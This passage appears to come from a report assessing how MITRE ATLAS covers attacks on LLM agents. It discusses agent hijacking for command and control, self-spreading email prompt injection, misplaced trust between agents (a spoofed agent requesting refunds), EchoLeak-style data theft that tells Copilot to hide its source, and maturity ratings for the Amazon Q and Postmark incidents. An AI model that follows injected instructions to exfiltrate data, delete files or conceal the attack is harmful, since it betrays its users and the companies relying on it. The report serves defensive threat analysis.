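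AI Agent (AML.T0108) covers attackers who take over an agent on a victim's system and use it to receive and carry out the attackers' orders. This goes further than SesameOp, in which ordinary malware only passed messages through an AI service. An agent may already have permission to run commands and visit websites, so the attacker may not need to install malware.

The idea was public well before the entry appeared in January 2026. Rehberger had raised it in September 2024. In Radware's exercise, which MITRE dates to September 2025, ChatGPT followed instructions sent by email.

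This gap probably did less harm than the one on tool poisoning, because by the end of 2025 ATLAS already covered the components of such an attack: an injection to take control, altered memory or settings to keep control, and tools to carry out the orders. The new entry mainly helps people who monitor a company's network for machines that keep contacting the same outside server. Without it, they might dismiss an agent's visits as normal browsing.

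### Attacks that pass from one agent to another

ATLAS has no entry specifically for attacks between agents, although LLM Prompt Self-Replication, thread poisoning and tool invocation each cover part of the problem.

These entries are adequate when the attack spreads through ordinary channels. In their exercise, Radware's researchers showed how a compromised ChatGPT account could collect addresses from the victim's mailbox and email the malicious prompt to them. Contacts whose own agents processed the message could become victims too. Each new infection would be an indirect prompt injection by email, which ATLAS describes well.

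The entries are less useful when agents work together directly. For example, one agent might read customers' emails and pass tasks to a second agent that can issue refunds. An attacker who controls or impersonates the first agent could request a refund, and the second might comply because it trusts the first. An analyst could label the refund as tool invocation, but that label leaves out the misplaced trust between the agents, which the company has to fix.

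OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, has separate categories for insecure communication between agents and for failures that spread from one agent to the next. The guide *MITRE ATLAS* reports that a mapping between ATLAS and this list covers all ten categories. The mapping could do so without a specific ATLAS entry for each category, because broad techniques such as prompt injection can match almost anything. Zenity says ATLAS often helps companies find blind spots in interactions between agents, but ATLAS lists no technique specific to those interactions.

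The gap exists partly because ATLAS requires evidence of attacks, while OWASP lists risks. Public demonstrations on commercial products were scarce in 2025, but after *AgentWorm* appeared in March 2026, there was enough evidence for at least a "feasible" entry.

The paper *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* classifies EchoLeak by its combination of ingredients: an email from outside, access to company data, a model that follows retrieved text, and a way to send data out. An ATLAS case study records the same ingredients as separate steps. The combined view is more useful for designing a system, because removing any one ingredient breaks the attack, while ATLAS is more useful for recording what an attacker did. Companies that use only ATLAS could check each technique and still miss several minor weaknesses that are dangerous in combination.

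OWASP's list also includes agents that go wrong by themselves, whereas ATLAS covers attackers, so harm that an agent does unprompted falls outside it.

### What the maturity ratings measure

In July 2026 MITRE still rated indirect prompt injection, RAG poisoning and context poisoning as demonstrated. It also rated tool invocation as demonstrated, but rated exfiltration and data destruction through tools as realized. This seems odd at first, because an attacker has to invoke a tool to destroy data through it.

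The ratings seem to reflect the case studies. With few exceptions, MITRE rates an entry discussed here "realized" if it has applied the entry to an incident, "demonstrated" if it has applied the entry only to exercises, and "feasible" if the entry has no case study. MITRE gave the Postmark and Amazon Q incidents labels for exfiltration and destruction through a tool, but gave neither the general label for tool invocation.

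MITRE's ratings can differ widely from what has happened in practice. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001), which is outside this report's main subject, covers fake voices and video that trick people into sending money or revealing passwords. MITRE gives it the lowest rating, feasible, even though the entry cites a reported $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup and a $35 million fraud involving a bank manager in Hong Kong.

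| Entry | Rating | Strongest evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated | The Skynet malware, which MITRE labels as direct; the injection failed in tests |
| RAG Poisoning | Demonstrated | No incident in ATLAS |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Demonstrated | Attempts by 31 companies to plant favourable memories |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated | No incident in which an attacker misled a working agent |
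| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized | Postmark, where the tool itself was malicious |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized | Amazon Q, where the code never ran |
| Deploy AI Agent | Realized | Amazon Q, for the same reason |

Context poisoning has the strongest case for a higher rating. Microsoft didn't show how many of the "Summarize with AI" attempts succeeded, but no agent deleted files in the Amazon Q incident either. If a failed attempt is enough for the Amazon Q entry, it should also be enough for context poisoning, unless the legitimate businesses behind the "Summarize with AI" attempts don't count as threat actors.

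The two ratings based on Amazon Q look too high. MITRE's record is also inconsistent about what happened. In the summary, MITRE quotes Amazon's statement that the code failed because of a syntax error, but in the list of steps it writes that the prompt "caused" the agent to use its tools to delete files and cloud resources. Someone who read only the steps would conclude that customers had lost data.

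The exfiltration rating is more justified, because Postmark's users did have email stolen. But the lower rating for tool invocation better indicates whether criminals have used a company's own agent to attack it.

### Reports of real attacks

MITRE added 12 incidents to ATLAS in 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. Skynet was the only one in which an attacker planted text for someone else's model to read, and that injection failed in tests. The others included stolen accounts, malicious software, jailbreaks and fraud. On this evidence, "demonstrated" was still a fair rating for indirect injection and RAG poisoning.

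Some descriptions of research overstate the record. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning that it worked on a live product, not that attackers used it. They also describe it as the first known case of an injection stealing data from such a system, but Embrace the Red had already taken conversations from ChatGPT this way in 2023. EchoLeak's advance was that it needed no click and no visit to a malicious page.

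In October 2026 MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK, its older catalogue, with new techniques that target or use AI and an account of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The breach is evidence that intruders find AI useful, but not that they have taken over a victim's assistant, so it has no direct bearing on the ratings for injection.

The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be with ordinary theft, because these attacks can leave the victim little to notice. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to reveal its source, and Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image. In ShadowLeak, the data went out from the provider's side. In both cases, the provider was better placed than its customers to find an attack. Microsoft said it knew of no customers affected by EchoLeak, but a company that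 relies on a hosted assistant usually cannot check such a statement.
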